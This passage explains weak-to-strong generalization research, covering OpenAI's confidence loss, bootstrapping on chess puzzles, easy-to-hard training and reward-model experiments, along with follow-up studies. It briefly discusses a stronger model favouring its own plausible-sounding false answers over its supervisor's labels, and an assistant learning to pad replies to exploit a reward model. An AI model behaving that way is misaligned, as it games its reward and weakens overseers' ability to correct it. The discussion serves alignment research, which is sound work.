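Training pushes the network's raw score with a strength equal to the distance between the student's probability and the target. That distance is 0.5 under plain finetuning and 0.15 when α is 0.5. When α is 0.75, the distance is 0.025 and the push is in the opposite direction.

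Without rounding, the mixture would use the student's 0.8 instead of 1, and the targets would be 0.55 and 0.675. Both are below 0.8, so the student would still move towards the weak label, but more slowly. Rounding raises the student's part of the target from 0.8 to 1, which pushes the student to become more certain.

The gradual rise in α over the first 20% of training probably gave the student time to learn what the task is before its own answers counted for much. Once α reaches 0.5, the target can't fall on the opposite side of 0.5 from the student's rounded answer, however sure the supervisor is. From then on, the supervisor's label on a review can't reverse the student's answer to that review, although training on other reviews still can. In the example above, the target passes 0.5 once α exceeds about 0.29, which happens about 8% of the way through training if the full value of α is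 0.75.

Giving the largest students an α of 0.75 and the others 0.5 makes sense, since a larger model's answers are more likely to be right. But the higher α may account for part of the loss's greater benefit for the largest students.

### A threshold that assumes balanced answers

Burns and colleagues rounded the probabilities using a threshold they adjusted for each batch so that exactly half the examples counted as positive. In a batch of 32, the 16 examples with the highest probabilities got a 1 and the rest got a 0. A review at 0.55 would therefore count as negative if most of the batch scored higher, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.5 would count it as positive.

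The moving threshold guards against the student learning to give every review the same label. Suppose a student gives almost every review a slightly higher than 0.5 probability of being positive. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, nearly all its rounded answers would be 1, and the confidence loss would push it towards calling everything positive. With the moving threshold, each rounded answer depends on how positive the student rates that review relative to the others.

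The threshold also gives the student information that is not in the individual weak labels, namely that half of the answers are positive. This was roughly true because the researchers had balanced their datasets, but it was seldom exactly true of a batch. If the examples come in random order, only about one in seven batches of 32 has exactly 16 positives, and even a perfect student would get the wrong rounded answer on an average of about two examples per batch.

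Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold assumes the answers are evenly balanced and is practical only for tasks with few possible answers. For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating the proportions from the weak supervisor's predictions. They found that the balancing made little or no difference for most datasets and pairs of models, but improved results significantly in a few settings.

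### The gain, and where the loss did harm

In the forum talk's example, the supervisor's accuracy is 62% and the ceiling is 90%, so a rise in PGR from 25% to nearly 80% would raise the student's accuracy from 69% to about 84%.

On many datasets, the students nearly reached their ceiling even with the smallest supervisors. They also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which was the purpose of the loss.

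The researchers held out GPT-4 and most of the datasets while developing the method, so this result is unlikely to come from tuning the method to the test. But all 22 datasets had two possible answers in roughly equal numbers, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks with many possible answers or an unknown balance between them.

The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain finetuning for smaller students, and it helped little or did harm when the supervisor and student were close in size. This is to be expected from how the loss works. When the two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so favouring the student's answer helps only if the student is right in more than half of those cases. GPT-4 is probably right that often when its supervisor is barely better than guessing, but a student only slightly larger than its supervisor may not be.

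The confidence loss made results worse on two or three datasets, which tended to be those where Burns and colleagues found inverse scaling even with ground-truth labels. Reinforcing a larger model's answers is likely to do harm on tasks where they are worse than a smaller model's.

A listener at the talk worried that the loss encourages a strong model to favour its own answers over its supervisor's. Burns replied that he thought less about transferring alignment from one model to another than about communicating the desired behaviour to the stronger one. This doesn't resolve the problem, because the loss reinforces whatever answer the student favours. On these datasets that answer was usually correct, but if a future model favoured false answers that sounded good to people, the loss would make it more confident in them.

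### What "GPT-3.5-level" means

Burns and colleagues write in the abstract that GPT-4, trained with a GPT-2-level supervisor and the confidence loss, recovered "close to GPT-3.5-level performance" on the text tasks. The phrase, which they don't define, most naturally means that the student was about as accurate as a model of GPT-3.5's ability would be after finetuning on ground truth. The comparison can't come from a direct test within their series of models, which includes neither GPT-3 nor GPT-3.5.

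A student can close most of the gap to GPT-4 and still rank below GPT-3.5 by this standard. In an invented example, models finetuned on ground truth score 62% at GPT-2's level, 78% at GPT-3's, 86% at GPT-3.5's and 90% at GPT-4's. A student at 84% would have a PGR of 0.79 but be less accurate than the GPT-3.5-level model.

In the introduction to OpenAI's blog post, Burns and colleagues again write "close to GPT-3.5-level performance", but in the results they write that the student "typically performs somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5". Both descriptions fit a student just short of GPT-3.5, but the second would also fit one only a little better than GPT-3, so it is the safer claim to repeat. The peer-reviewed version of the paper keeps the stronger wording.

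The researchers finetuned a separate student for each dataset, and each student only chose between two answers, so neither version is about general ability. In the blog post's introduction, Burns and colleagues also claim that a GPT-2-level model can elicit "most of GPT-4's capabilities", which is much broader than anything they measured. Later in the post, they note that the method does not work on ChatGPT preference data.

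### Methods that brought little or nothing

Burns and colleagues tried many methods besides the confidence loss. They describe these in an appendix and caution that they did not tune each one fully, so some might work with more effort.

| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering by confidence | Trains only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the supervisor is most confident | Helped when weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not at 70% to 80% |
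| Simpler confidence penalties | Reward any probability far from 0.5 | Early gains with linear probes, but generally worse than the confidence loss in full finetuning |
| Product loss | Sets the target by multiplying the two models' probabilities | Consistent gains on two text tasks, but much worse than the confidence loss |
| Weight regularization | Restrains the network's weights with stronger weight decay or dropout | No significant gain |
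| LoRA | Limits finetuning to a small, low-rank change in each layer | No gain at any rank tried |
| Data augmentation | Has the student rephrase each input and trains it to answer both versions alike | No gain on the datasets tried |
| Weight averaging | Keeps a running average of the weights during training | No gain |

Filtering looked promising because the supervisors' probabilities were well calibrated, so their most confident labels were also the most accurate. But filtering discards at least 80% of the examples, and the ones it keeps are probably the easy ones. Researchers have continued to use it as a point of comparison. Wen and colleagues included it among their hand-tuned baselines, most of which reached a PGR of only about 0.2.

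Weight decay, dropout and LoRA all limit how finetuning can change the student. They may have failed because they hinder learning from the correct weak labels as well as the incorrect ones. Burns and colleagues suggest that these methods could matter more when a student can fit the weak labels well, since their own large students fit them fairly poorly.

### EleutherAI's test with public models

EleutherAI tested the confidence loss, which it used by default with α at 0.5, on a pair of models from different families. The supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and the student was Meta's Llama 3 8B. The student outperformed the supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement, which also shows that a student can improve on a supervisor from a different model family.

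To see what the confidence loss itself contributed, EleutherAI compared it with plain finetuning. The loss did better on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the advantage was not statistically significant. A test of the average difference gave a p-value of 0.135, and a test based on the ranked sizes of the differences gave 0.079. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the loss made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

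Doing better on 16 of 21 datasets looks more impressive than those p-values, since a fair coin would come up heads at least that often only about 1.3% of the time. The p-values are less impressive because both of EleutherAI's tests also take the size of the differences into account, so the five datasets where the loss did worse must have tended to show larger differences than the sixteen where it did better.

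The test differed from OpenAI's in ways that might have affected the result. EleutherAI finetuned with LoRA. Because it fed the model one example at a time, it set the threshold at the median of the student's last 32 predictions. It also measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" example above a randomly chosen "no" example. ROC AUC depends only on the ranking, so it would not improve if the confidence loss mainly helped a student put the dividing line between "yes" and "no" in the right place, even though accuracy would.

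EleutherAI gives the size of its models as a reason not to extend its result to larger ones. In OpenAI's results, the loss made little difference at roughly the sizes EleutherAI used, and the large gains came from much larger students. EleutherAI's result is therefore consistent with OpenAI's and neither confirms nor contradicts the 80% figure.

EleutherAI also had the student relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy of the student on the new labels, and repeated the process. Performance did not consistently improve. EleutherAI expects that after many rounds the student might settle on whatever pattern is most natural for it to learn, even if that pattern is unrelated to the task. The listener had much the same worry about the confidence loss.

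Because this and several other methods failed, EleutherAI suggests that plain finetuning may already bring out nearly everything the strong model "knows" about these tasks. That is possible, but students often scored below their ceilings. The difference could be knowledge that none of the methods drew out, or something the ceiling model learned from the ground-truth labels.

### Choosing when to use the weak label

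The confidence loss gives the student's answers the same weight on every example, whether or not the student knows the subject. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) proposed choosing between the student's answer and the weak label for each example. They train the strong model to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. If the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar examples.

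They built their experiments on OpenAI's released code and its default settings, with Qwen-14B as the student and either the real GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor. They compared their method with plain finetuning and the confidence loss on three of OpenAI's datasets: SciQ (science), BoolQ (reading comprehension) and CosmosQA (common sense).

| Supervisor | Dataset | PGR, plain finetuning | PGR, confidence loss | PGR, selective method |
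|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21% | 21% | 45% |

The confidence loss improved on plain finetuning in four of the six cases and made almost no difference in one. In the remaining case, BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, student accuracy fell from 65.9% with plain finetuning to 62.2% with the confidence loss, below the supervisor's 64.9%.

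That failure doesn't fit OpenAI's finding that the loss helps most when the supervisor is much weaker than the student. The student may have learned very little about the task from GPT-2's labels, as the PGR of 4% under plain finetuning suggests. The loss would then have reinforced answers not much better than the supervisor's. However, the tables have no error bars, and three datasets are too few to establish a pattern. Qwen-14B is also far smaller than GPT-4, and the released code uses the lower α of 0.5 and a different phase-in.

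The selective method did best in all six comparisons, but it received extra training that the other two methods did not. Lang and colleagues used ground-truth answers to a separate set of science questions to train the strong model to estimate which questions it could answer correctly. They also tested a variant that received this training but didn't use the estimates to choose labels. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, the variant reached a PGR of 64% on SciQ, compared with 45% for plain finetuning and 71% for the full method. Much of the gain on SciQ therefore didn't depend on selecting labels.

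For the method to work on superhuman models, the estimates would need to stay reliable on questions harder than any people can check. Lang and colleagues tested this by training the estimates on the science questions alone and applying them to other subjects. They measured how often the estimates ranked a question the model could answer above one it could not, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. The score was 89% on SciQ, which covers similar material, and 79% on BoolQ. It was 48% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems the model found much harder, so the estimates were no use there for picking out the answers the student should keep.

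## Chess puzzles: plain finetuning and bootstrapping

On chess puzzles, plain finetuning recovered a smaller share of the performance gap as the student got larger, which was a different weakness from the one it had on text. OpenAI's researchers therefore tried bootstrapping, which passes labels up a chain of increasingly large models, and it gave their best results on chess. The confidence loss suits yes-or-no questions and is less suited to chess, where a typical position has about thirty legal moves.

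### The task

The puzzles come from Lichess, a free chess website. Each consists of a position and the sequence of best moves from there. Burns and colleagues asked the models only for the first move. Izmailov explained in the group's forum talk that the puzzles are constructed so that each position has only one good move. A model's accuracy is the fraction of puzzles on which it writes that move.

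The model is given only a list of the moves played so far and has to write the next one, so it must work out from the text where the pieces are. In the paper's easy example, the list ends with White's 22nd move, Rc1, which attacks Black's queen with a rook. The correct answer is "Qxc1+", meaning that the queen takes the rook on c1 and gives check. White's bishop can take the queen, but that unblocks Black's rook, which can then move to e1 and give checkmate. The model gets full credit for "Qxc1+" whether or not it could have found the checkmate.

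Lichess rates each puzzle's difficulty by treating every attempt as a game between the puzzle and the solver. It adjusts both ratings after each result, so a puzzle that strong solvers fail ends up with a high rating. The paper's easy example is rated 695 and its hard example 2253. The hard puzzle's position comes after 41 moves by each side, and the answer is a queen move that neither captures a piece nor gives check.

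Burns and colleagues wrote the puzzles as move lists to match the format of the chess games in the models' pretraining data. Those games were only between players rated 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player, and the moves they played were not always the best ones. The base models had therefore already learned to continue a game with a plausible move, and finetuning had to steer them towards the best move.

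*Trust Functions* (2026), a paper on learning when to rely on a weak supervisor's labels, also uses chess puzzles but changes the prompt format to list each side's pieces and their squares. The model doesn't have to reconstruct the position, but the prompt looks less like an ordinary game record. A base model's accuracy could therefore differ between the two formats even if its understanding of chess were the same.

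### Plain finetuning

Each student trained on 50,000 puzzles that its supervisor had labelled. With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero, and students of all sizes were about equally accurate. Results were much better with larger supervisors, and PGR could exceed 40% when the student was only a little larger than its supervisor. Izmailov's rough example of a small gap was GPT-3 supervising GPT-3.5.

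For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the reverse of the trend on text. Larger students didn't necessarily play worse, since PGR also falls when accuracy stays the same and the ceiling rises.

In the 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues wrote that the shape of the accuracy curves might indicate inverse scaling, with the largest students becoming less accurate than somewhat smaller ones. The ICML version omits that remark. Flat accuracy is the safer description of the results with the smallest supervisors. Even that is discouraging, because if human supervision worked this way, developers could build more capable models without getting better answers from them.

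The researchers don't know why the trend differed between chess and text, but it may be because weak chess supervisors give mostly wrong labels. On a balanced yes-or-no task, any supervisor that is better than guessing is right more than half the time, whereas a chess supervisor can be far better than guessing and still get most puzzles wrong. A random legal move would be right about 3% of the time, so a supervisor that solves 10% of puzzles has learned something about chess. But of 50,000 moves it gave the student, 45,000 would be wrong.

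The chess students were also trained without the supervisor's probabilities, so every label counted equally. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels, but for both chess and text, this helped only when the labels were very inaccurate.

Disagreeing with the supervisor is also less useful in chess. A student that rejects a wrong label on a yes-or-no question is automatically right, but a chess student may replace one wrong move with another. Larger chess students agreed with their supervisors less often, but with the smallest supervisors they were not noticeably more accurate.

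### How bootstrapping works

Bootstrapping was an old idea in alignment research. People would align a model only slightly more capable than themselves, use it to help align the next, more capable model, and repeat, rather than trying to align a far more capable one directly. Burns and colleagues cite proposals from 2018 onwards, including OpenAI's own plan for the Superalignment team. Their setup let them try a version of bootstrapping with real models.

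They used four model sizes, from the smallest supervisor in the chain to the final student:

1. Finetune model 1 on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers.
2. Have model 1 label 50,000 new puzzles, and finetune model 2 on those labels.
3. Have model 2 label another 50,000 new puzzles, and finetune model 3 on those labels.
4. Have model 3 label a further 50,000 new puzzles, and finetune model 4, the final student, on those labels.

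This makes three rounds of weak-to-strong training, with two models between the original supervisor and the final student. Only model 1 trains on correct answers.

Each round needs new puzzles. If model 2 labelled the puzzles it had just trained on, it could repeat the moves it had memorised from model 1, and model 3 would learn little more than model 1 could have taught it. The original supervisor must not label its own training examples for the same reason. The final student trains on 50,000 labels, as under plain finetuning, but the full chain uses 200,000 training puzzles instead of 100,000.

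Bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the larger students. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas under plain finetuning it had levelled off as the gap between student and supervisor widened. Burns and colleagues plot this result but don't state a typical PGR in the text, so there is no single figure to compare with the 80% for the confidence loss.

### Why it helped on chess but not on reward modeling

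Bootstrapping was a natural method to try on chess because plain finetuning had worked well when the gap between models was small and badly when it was large. The table below uses invented accuracies to show how several small steps could beat one large one. Each model's ceiling is the accuracy it would reach if trained on correct answers. A direct step from model 1 to model 4 recovers 5% of the gap. Each step in the two chains recovers a fixed share of the difference between the labelling model's score and the next model's ceiling, 40% in one chain and 20% in the other.

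| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | PGR of model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 10% | 30% | 55% | 80% | |
| One direct step | 10% | | | 14% | 5% |
| Chain, 40% per step | 10% | 18% | 33% | 52% | 60% |
| Chain, 20% per step | 10% | 14% | 22% | 34% | 34% |

Assuming 40% recovery at each step of the chain is optimistic. Burns and colleagues measured PGRs above 40% with supervisors trained on correct answers, whereas the intermediate models in a chain are trained on weaker models' labels. In the example, model 2 would solve 30% of puzzles after training on correct answers but solves only 18% after learning from model 1, so its labels are much worse than its size would suggest. Even if each small step recovers only 20%, the chain still does far better than the direct step.

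The researchers first saw promising results from bootstrapping in experiments with linear probes, which train only a new final layer. In preliminary experiments beyond chess, however, it brought only small gains on text tasks and none on reward modeling. In the ICML version, Burns and colleagues conjecture that this is because PGR on those tasks stayed roughly constant or rose as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so there was less to gain from splitting a large step into smaller ones.

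That explains why the gains would be smaller, but not why they would vanish. Bootstrapping should still help somewhat if PGR is constant. For example, if each step in the table recovered 10% of the gap, a direct step from model 1 would bring model 4 to 17%, while the chain would bring it to about 23%, because its last supervisor would be more accurate than model 1.

There are at least two possible explanations for why bootstrapping showed no benefit on reward modeling. The gain may have been too small to detect, since the smallest and largest models were much closer in accuracy than on chess. Or the intermediate models may have been worse supervisors than their accuracy suggests. If model 2 has picked up model 1's systematic mistakes, it will pass them on to model 3, even when it labels new examples. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

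Mistakes would have more chances to accumulate in a longer chain. In the ICML version, Burns and colleagues ask whether bootstrapping leads to "model collapse", a decline in quality when models train on the output of earlier models over many generations. Three rounds on chess showed no decline, but aligning increasingly capable systems in practice might take many more rounds.

In the 2023 version of the paper, Burns and colleagues called bootstrapping a "plausible" direction and warned that the basic method would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors. The ICML version calls bootstrapping "promising" and leaves out the warning, although it reports the same results.

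### The same model without finetuning

An appendix compares the chess students with a simple baseline, in which the base model is given the move list and continues the game without finetuning. This baseline is strong because the prompt has the same format as the game records from pretraining. Its accuracy increases with model size.

Some large students finetuned on labels from much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models without finetuning. Accuracy without finetuning rises with model size, while the accuracy of students with the smallest supervisors stays about flat, so the largest students are the most likely to do worse after finetuning.

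PGR cannot show this, because the formula leaves out the model's score before finetuning. In a hypothetical case, a supervisor solves 15% of puzzles, the student solves 25%, and the ceiling is 80%. The student outperforms its supervisor, and PGR is 15%. But if the model already solved 40% before finetuning, then finetuning lowered its score by 15 percentage points. With that 40% as the baseline instead of the supervisor's 15%, the formula would give −38%.

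This weakens the claim that weak supervision draws out what a strong model knows. A student may beat its supervisor because of ability that the base model would have shown anyway. Researchers can credit the weak labels with drawing out that ability only if the student also beats the base model. Some chess students failed this test, and their labels evidently suppressed ability that was already available. Others may have passed, but a positive PGR alone doesn't show which ones did.

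The mechanism is probably imitation of the supervisor, which the researchers worried about from the start. Before finetuning, the model writes the sort of move that a player rated 1800 or higher might make. Finetuning teaches it to write the move that a much smaller model would produce. The student learns to look for the best move instead of an ordinary one when the supervisor is good enough, but with a very poor supervisor it may mostly learn to play badly.

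Chess is unusually favourable to the untrained model, though, because pretraining had already taught it to respond to a move list with a move. It could attempt the puzzles without any labels. A base model given a long program won't necessarily judge whether the program is safe, so it would need labels at least to learn the task. The chess comparison is a reason to report an untrained baseline wherever possible, but it doesn't show that weak labels are useless on tasks the model wouldn't otherwise attempt.

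Developers could also run the baseline in real use, since it requires no correct answers. Choosing between it and the student would be harder, because developers might not know that finetuning had made the model worse, since the student would have become better at matching the only labels they had.

### Training on easy puzzles only

A supervisor can also be weak because it labels easy cases correctly but cannot label hard ones at all. This might be true of people supervising a superhuman system if they left out every example they were unsure about. In the forum talk, Izmailov hoped that clear concepts could be elicited "with supervision on easier examples." Burns and colleagues call this easy-to-hard generalization, and they tested it on chess with correct labels throughout.

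The researchers finetuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. Each training set had 50,000 puzzles, except the one for the 800 cutoff, which had 25,000 because the dataset didn't contain enough puzzles rated that low. They then tested the models on puzzles of all difficulties and separately on those rated 2000 or higher.

Even after training on only the easiest puzzles, the models generally did well on the full test set and outperformed the untrained model. The improvement extended beyond the training range, often to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as the untrained model or slightly worse.

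Here again, the result has to be compared with the untrained baseline. If a model solved just as many puzzles rated above 2000 before finetuning, then training on puzzles rated below 800 contributed nothing to that performance, even though the model appears to have generalized a long way. The experiment also suggests that wrong labels are not the only obstacle to supervising difficult work, since removing every mistake from the labels didn't help on the hardest puzzles.

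The ratings are an imperfect measure of how hard a puzzle is for a model. They reflect how well people do on a puzzle's full sequence of moves, while the models only had to find the first move. A puzzle might have an obvious first move and a difficult continuation, or be easy for people but hard for a model.

Burns and colleagues ran similar experiments on text, where most datasets have no difficulty ratings. They defined an example's difficulty by the smallest model that, along with every larger model, answered it correctly. If only the second-smallest of four models got an example wrong, the example had the third-smallest model's difficulty level. They then trained models on correctly labelled examples up to a chosen difficulty, keeping the number of training examples the same each time.

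Training on easy examples alone generally gave lower accuracy than including harder ones, even when every label was correct. The exception was small models, whose accuracy began to fall once the examples became too difficult for them to fit. Large models often did well after training only on easy examples, which is more encouraging than the chess result.

In another version, the researchers asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier and turned its comparisons into difficulty scores. They trained students on the easiest 30% or 50% of examples, and in preliminary results accuracy rose more steeply with student size than it had with weak labels. The scores may have been unreliable, however, because GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context can make them easier for small models. The "easy" training sets would then have included some hard questions, which would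 have made the task easier by leaving the students less generalizing to do.

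## Reward modeling: the weakest results

Of OpenAI's three tasks, reward modeling is the closest to how developers align models in practice, and it gave the worst results. Plain finetuning usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. Generative finetuning, an extra stage of training on the text of the replies, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, but the students were still far below their ceilings.

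### Scoring two replies

Each example contains a conversation between a user and an assistant that ends with a user message, two candidate replies to that message, and a record of which reply a human rater preferred. A model that guesses at random will pick the preferred reply half the time. Burns and colleagues took the examples from a private mixture of datasets that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

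In an invented example, a user asks why a loaf of bread didn't rise. Reply A suggests old yeast or a cold kitchen. Reply B is longer and friendlier but recommends mixing the yeast with boiling water, which would kill it. The rater preferred A. Each model scores the two replies separately, and the sigmoid function turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

| | Score for A | Score for B | A minus B | Probability that the rater prefers A |
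|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 1.1 | 1.5 | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| Student, during training | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.77 |

The supervisor is slightly wrong here, and the student is right. But the student trains on the weak label of 0.40, not the rater's choice, so plain finetuning will lower its score for A and raise its score for B. The student will keep getting such comparisons right only if what it learns from the supervisor's correct labels outweighs the effect of labels like this one.

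The models score each reply separately because a reward model in RLHF has to rate the assistant's reply without a second one to compare it with.

The student in this experiment was trained for the same task as a real reward model, on data from a real product, so poor results here are more worrying than poor results on chess puzzles. However, the researchers took accuracy on new comparisons as the goal and did not go on to the reinforcement learning step.

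Accuracy on such comparisons may not be enough, because the assistant's replies change as it trains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and how well it predicts them on the replies of the assistant trained against it. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer replies tend to win. That could help it predict the original comparisons, but an assistant trained against it may learn to pad its answers. Burns and colleagues left it to future work to test whether their students' scores would hold up when an assistant is trained against them.

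### Plain finetuning

Students usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap in reward modeling, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor and student were fairly close in size. On chess, they could recover more than 40% when the difference in size was small. In reward modeling, the share recovered also stayed roughly constant as the difference in size grew, whereas on the NLP tasks larger students had made better use of the weak labels.

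Burns and colleagues plot the accuracies on a scale from 60% to 72%, so the gap between the weakest supervisor and the highest ceiling is probably no more than about 12 points, despite the huge range of model sizes. Recovering 10% of such a gap would improve accuracy by about one point.

The table below uses invented accuracies from within that range, with a supervisor at 61% and a ceiling at 71%.

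| | Accuracy | Correct out of 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 61% | 610 |
| Student with a PGR of 10% | 62% | 620 |
| Student with a PGR of 20% | 63% | 630 |
| Student with a PGR of 40% | 65% | 650 |
| Ceiling | 71% | 710 |

A one-point lead means little for any single pair of models. On a test set of 5,000 comparisons, for example, chance would typically shift a model's measured accuracy by about 0.7 points. But the same small lead appeared across nearly all the pairs, which is the evidence that students really outperformed their supervisors.

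### Generative finetuning

In the ICML version of the paper, Burns and colleagues suggest that plain finetuning may have done badly because the comparison task is not "salient" in base models. They mean that a base model may not represent the difference between a better and a worse reply in a form that finetuning can easily draw out. Pretraining teaches the model to predict many kinds of text, which may rarely require judging which of two assistant replies a rater would prefer.

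A model can make a subject more salient by practising on relevant text, without any labels. The researchers cite a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever, in which a model that had learned to predict the text of online reviews developed a clear internal representation of whether a review was positive. Burns and colleagues tried the same idea on the ChatGPT data:

1. Take the conversations and replies from the comparison data, and remove the record of which replies the raters preferred.
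2. Train the base model to predict the text of every reply, good or bad, given the conversation before it.
3. Finetune the resulting model on the weak labels, as before.
4. For the ceiling, put another copy of the base model through step 2 and finetune it on ground truth.

Developers often start a reward model from a model already finetuned on demonstrations of good behaviour. The researchers instead finetuned on the replies in their comparison data, so they did not need new demonstrations. They included even the replies that raters ranked worst, so the model should not have learned from this stage which replies the raters preferred.

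Generative finetuning also improved the models trained on ground truth, so the ceiling had to be measured with generative finetuning too. Suppose a supervisor is 62% accurate, the original ceiling is 70%, and generative finetuning raises the student from 62.8% to 64.25% and the ceiling to 71%. The student's PGR rises from 10% to 25%. Measured against the old ceiling, it would be 28%, which would overstate the gain from weak labels because part of the improvement also occurs with correct labels.

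Generative finetuning raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against the adjusted ceiling. In the main experiment, only the student and the ceiling model had this extra training. PGR still improved when the supervisor had it too.

OpenAI does not appear to have tested the method on GPT-4 for reward modeling. The reward modeling plots stop at about a hundredth of GPT-4's compute, and the summary chart uses a "3.5-level" student, while the charts for text and chess use GPT-4.

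The highest PGR that Burns and colleagues report for reward modeling is 30% to 40%. They reached it by combining generative finetuning with ideal early stopping, which uses ground truth to choose the stopping point. The figure is therefore an estimate of what a perfect stopping rule might achieve rather than the result of a usable method.

Burns and colleagues write that recovering 30% to 40% of the performance gap would make reward modeling competitive with the text and chess results. This is true only when the comparison is with plain finetuning on those tasks. On text, the confidence loss recovered nearly 80% of the gap without using ground truth to choose the stopping point.

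The researchers also raise a problem with generative finetuning. People or stronger models may have written some of the replies in the data, so a student that learns to predict them may be learning from writers more capable than its supervisor. No such replies would exist for a system more capable than any person or other model. They suggest collecting replies only from weaker models to measure how much of the gain comes from good examples and how much from practice with the format.

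### Why this task did worse

Burns and colleagues list the difference between text and reward modeling as an open question. Two possible explanations for the chess results don't apply to reward modeling, because its supervisors were right more than half the time and gave soft labels. The explanations that follow are conjecture.

Low salience has the most direct support of the explanations, since a method designed to increase salience raised PGR. That support is limited, because the method might have worked due to the stronger writers' replies, and students trained with it still recovered only about 20% to 30% of the gap.

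Noise in human preferences is another possible explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes human preferences as "not a single deterministic function". Two raters may disagree about the same pair of replies, both with good reasons. Such disagreement probably helps explain why even the ceiling was not much above 70%.

Purely random noise in the test labels would not lower PGR, though. If a fraction n of the labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of:

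a(1 − n) + (1 − a)n = n + (1 − 2n)a

Label noise shrinks the difference in measured accuracy between any two models by the same factor, 1 − 2n, where n is the fraction of labels that are wrong. This factor cancels out in the formula for PGR. For example, with 20% of the labels wrong, true accuracies of 70%, 73% and 85% for the supervisor, student and ceiling are measured as 62%, 63.8% and 71%. PGR is 20% in both cases.

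The student could recover less of the gap between supervisor and ceiling if raters had consistent preferences that pretraining doesn't teach. Suppose OpenAI's raters followed a rule about when the assistant should ask a clarifying question. The ceiling model could learn the rule from 100,000 correct labels, while a small supervisor might miss it. The student then couldn't learn the rule, because it would be neither in the weak labels nor in what the student had learned in pretraining. That part of the gap would be knowledge about these particular raters, which no method of drawing out existing abilities could recover.

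The training settings also differed, including the number of epochs, batch size and use of early stopping. Early stopping probably explains little of the difference, since even ideal stopping added only about 5 points of PGR on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues don't report experiments that separate the effects of the other settings.

A low PGR may also explain why the confidence loss failed on this data. If a supervisor is 62% accurate, a student is 63% accurate, and they disagree on 15% of comparisons, then the student is right in 8 of every 15 disagreements and the supervisor in the other 7. Reinforcing the student's answer in every disagreement would therefore reinforce the correct answer only slightly more than half the time.

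### Results on public preference data

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the experiment on the private ChatGPT data, but researchers have run similar ones on public comparisons. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on six datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They used two pairs of models, one from Meta's Llama family (a 1-billion-parameter model supervising an 8-billion-parameter one) and one from Alibaba's Qwen3 family (1.7 billion supervising 8 billion). The table gives the results of plain finetuning, with the student's gain over its supervisor in percentage points.

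| Dataset | Llama: gain | Llama: PGR | Qwen3: gain | Qwen3: PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 1.71 | 32% | −3.06 | −88% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.13 | 99% | 0.45 | 173% |
| UltraFeedback | 1.74 | 73% | −0.41 | −89% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 3.09 | 123% | 1.48 | 161% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.91 | 146% | 0.82 | about 1,000% |
| RAIL | 1.03 | 56% | −0.51 | −19% |

These results don't support a general rule that weak labels recover about 10% of the gap on preference data. The most extreme value was the Qwen3 student's PGR of about 1,000% on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the student gained less than one point. The PGR was so high because the ceiling was only about 0.08 points above the supervisor. The gains in points are easier to interpret, and most are small, as they were in OpenAI's experiments.

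The confidence loss was no more reliable here than on OpenAI's data. It beat plain finetuning in six of the twelve cases and did worse in the other six. Le and colleagues had more success with a penalty that keeps the student's internal representations close to what they were before finetuning, which beat plain finetuning in eleven cases and tied in the twelfth. This fits the idea that the large model already represents something useful about preferences and that training on weak labels can damage that representation. However, the Llama models had already been trained as assistants, so they may have started with more information about preferred replies than OpenAI's base models did.

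Le and colleagues also tested each student on the other datasets in its category. Students trained with plain finetuning still outperformed their supervisors in 22 of 24 tests, but they averaged 6.4 points below the ceiling, compared with 1.0 on their own datasets. Le and colleagues attribute only about 1.2 of the 6.4 points to the weak labels. Most of the shortfall would remain with correct labels, because one group of raters' preferences in one set of replies only imperfectly predict another group's preferences in a different set.

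### Anthropic's automated study

In 2026, Anthropic used public preference data to test whether AI agents could find better weak-to-strong methods. Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, and trained both on comparisons from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test set combined new comparisons from those sources with others from the reward-model benchmarks RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, so a method that learned only the quirks of the training data would score lower.

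Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand. These included training on all the weak labels, training only on the high-confidence ones, and having the strong model write critiques to help the supervisor. The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23.

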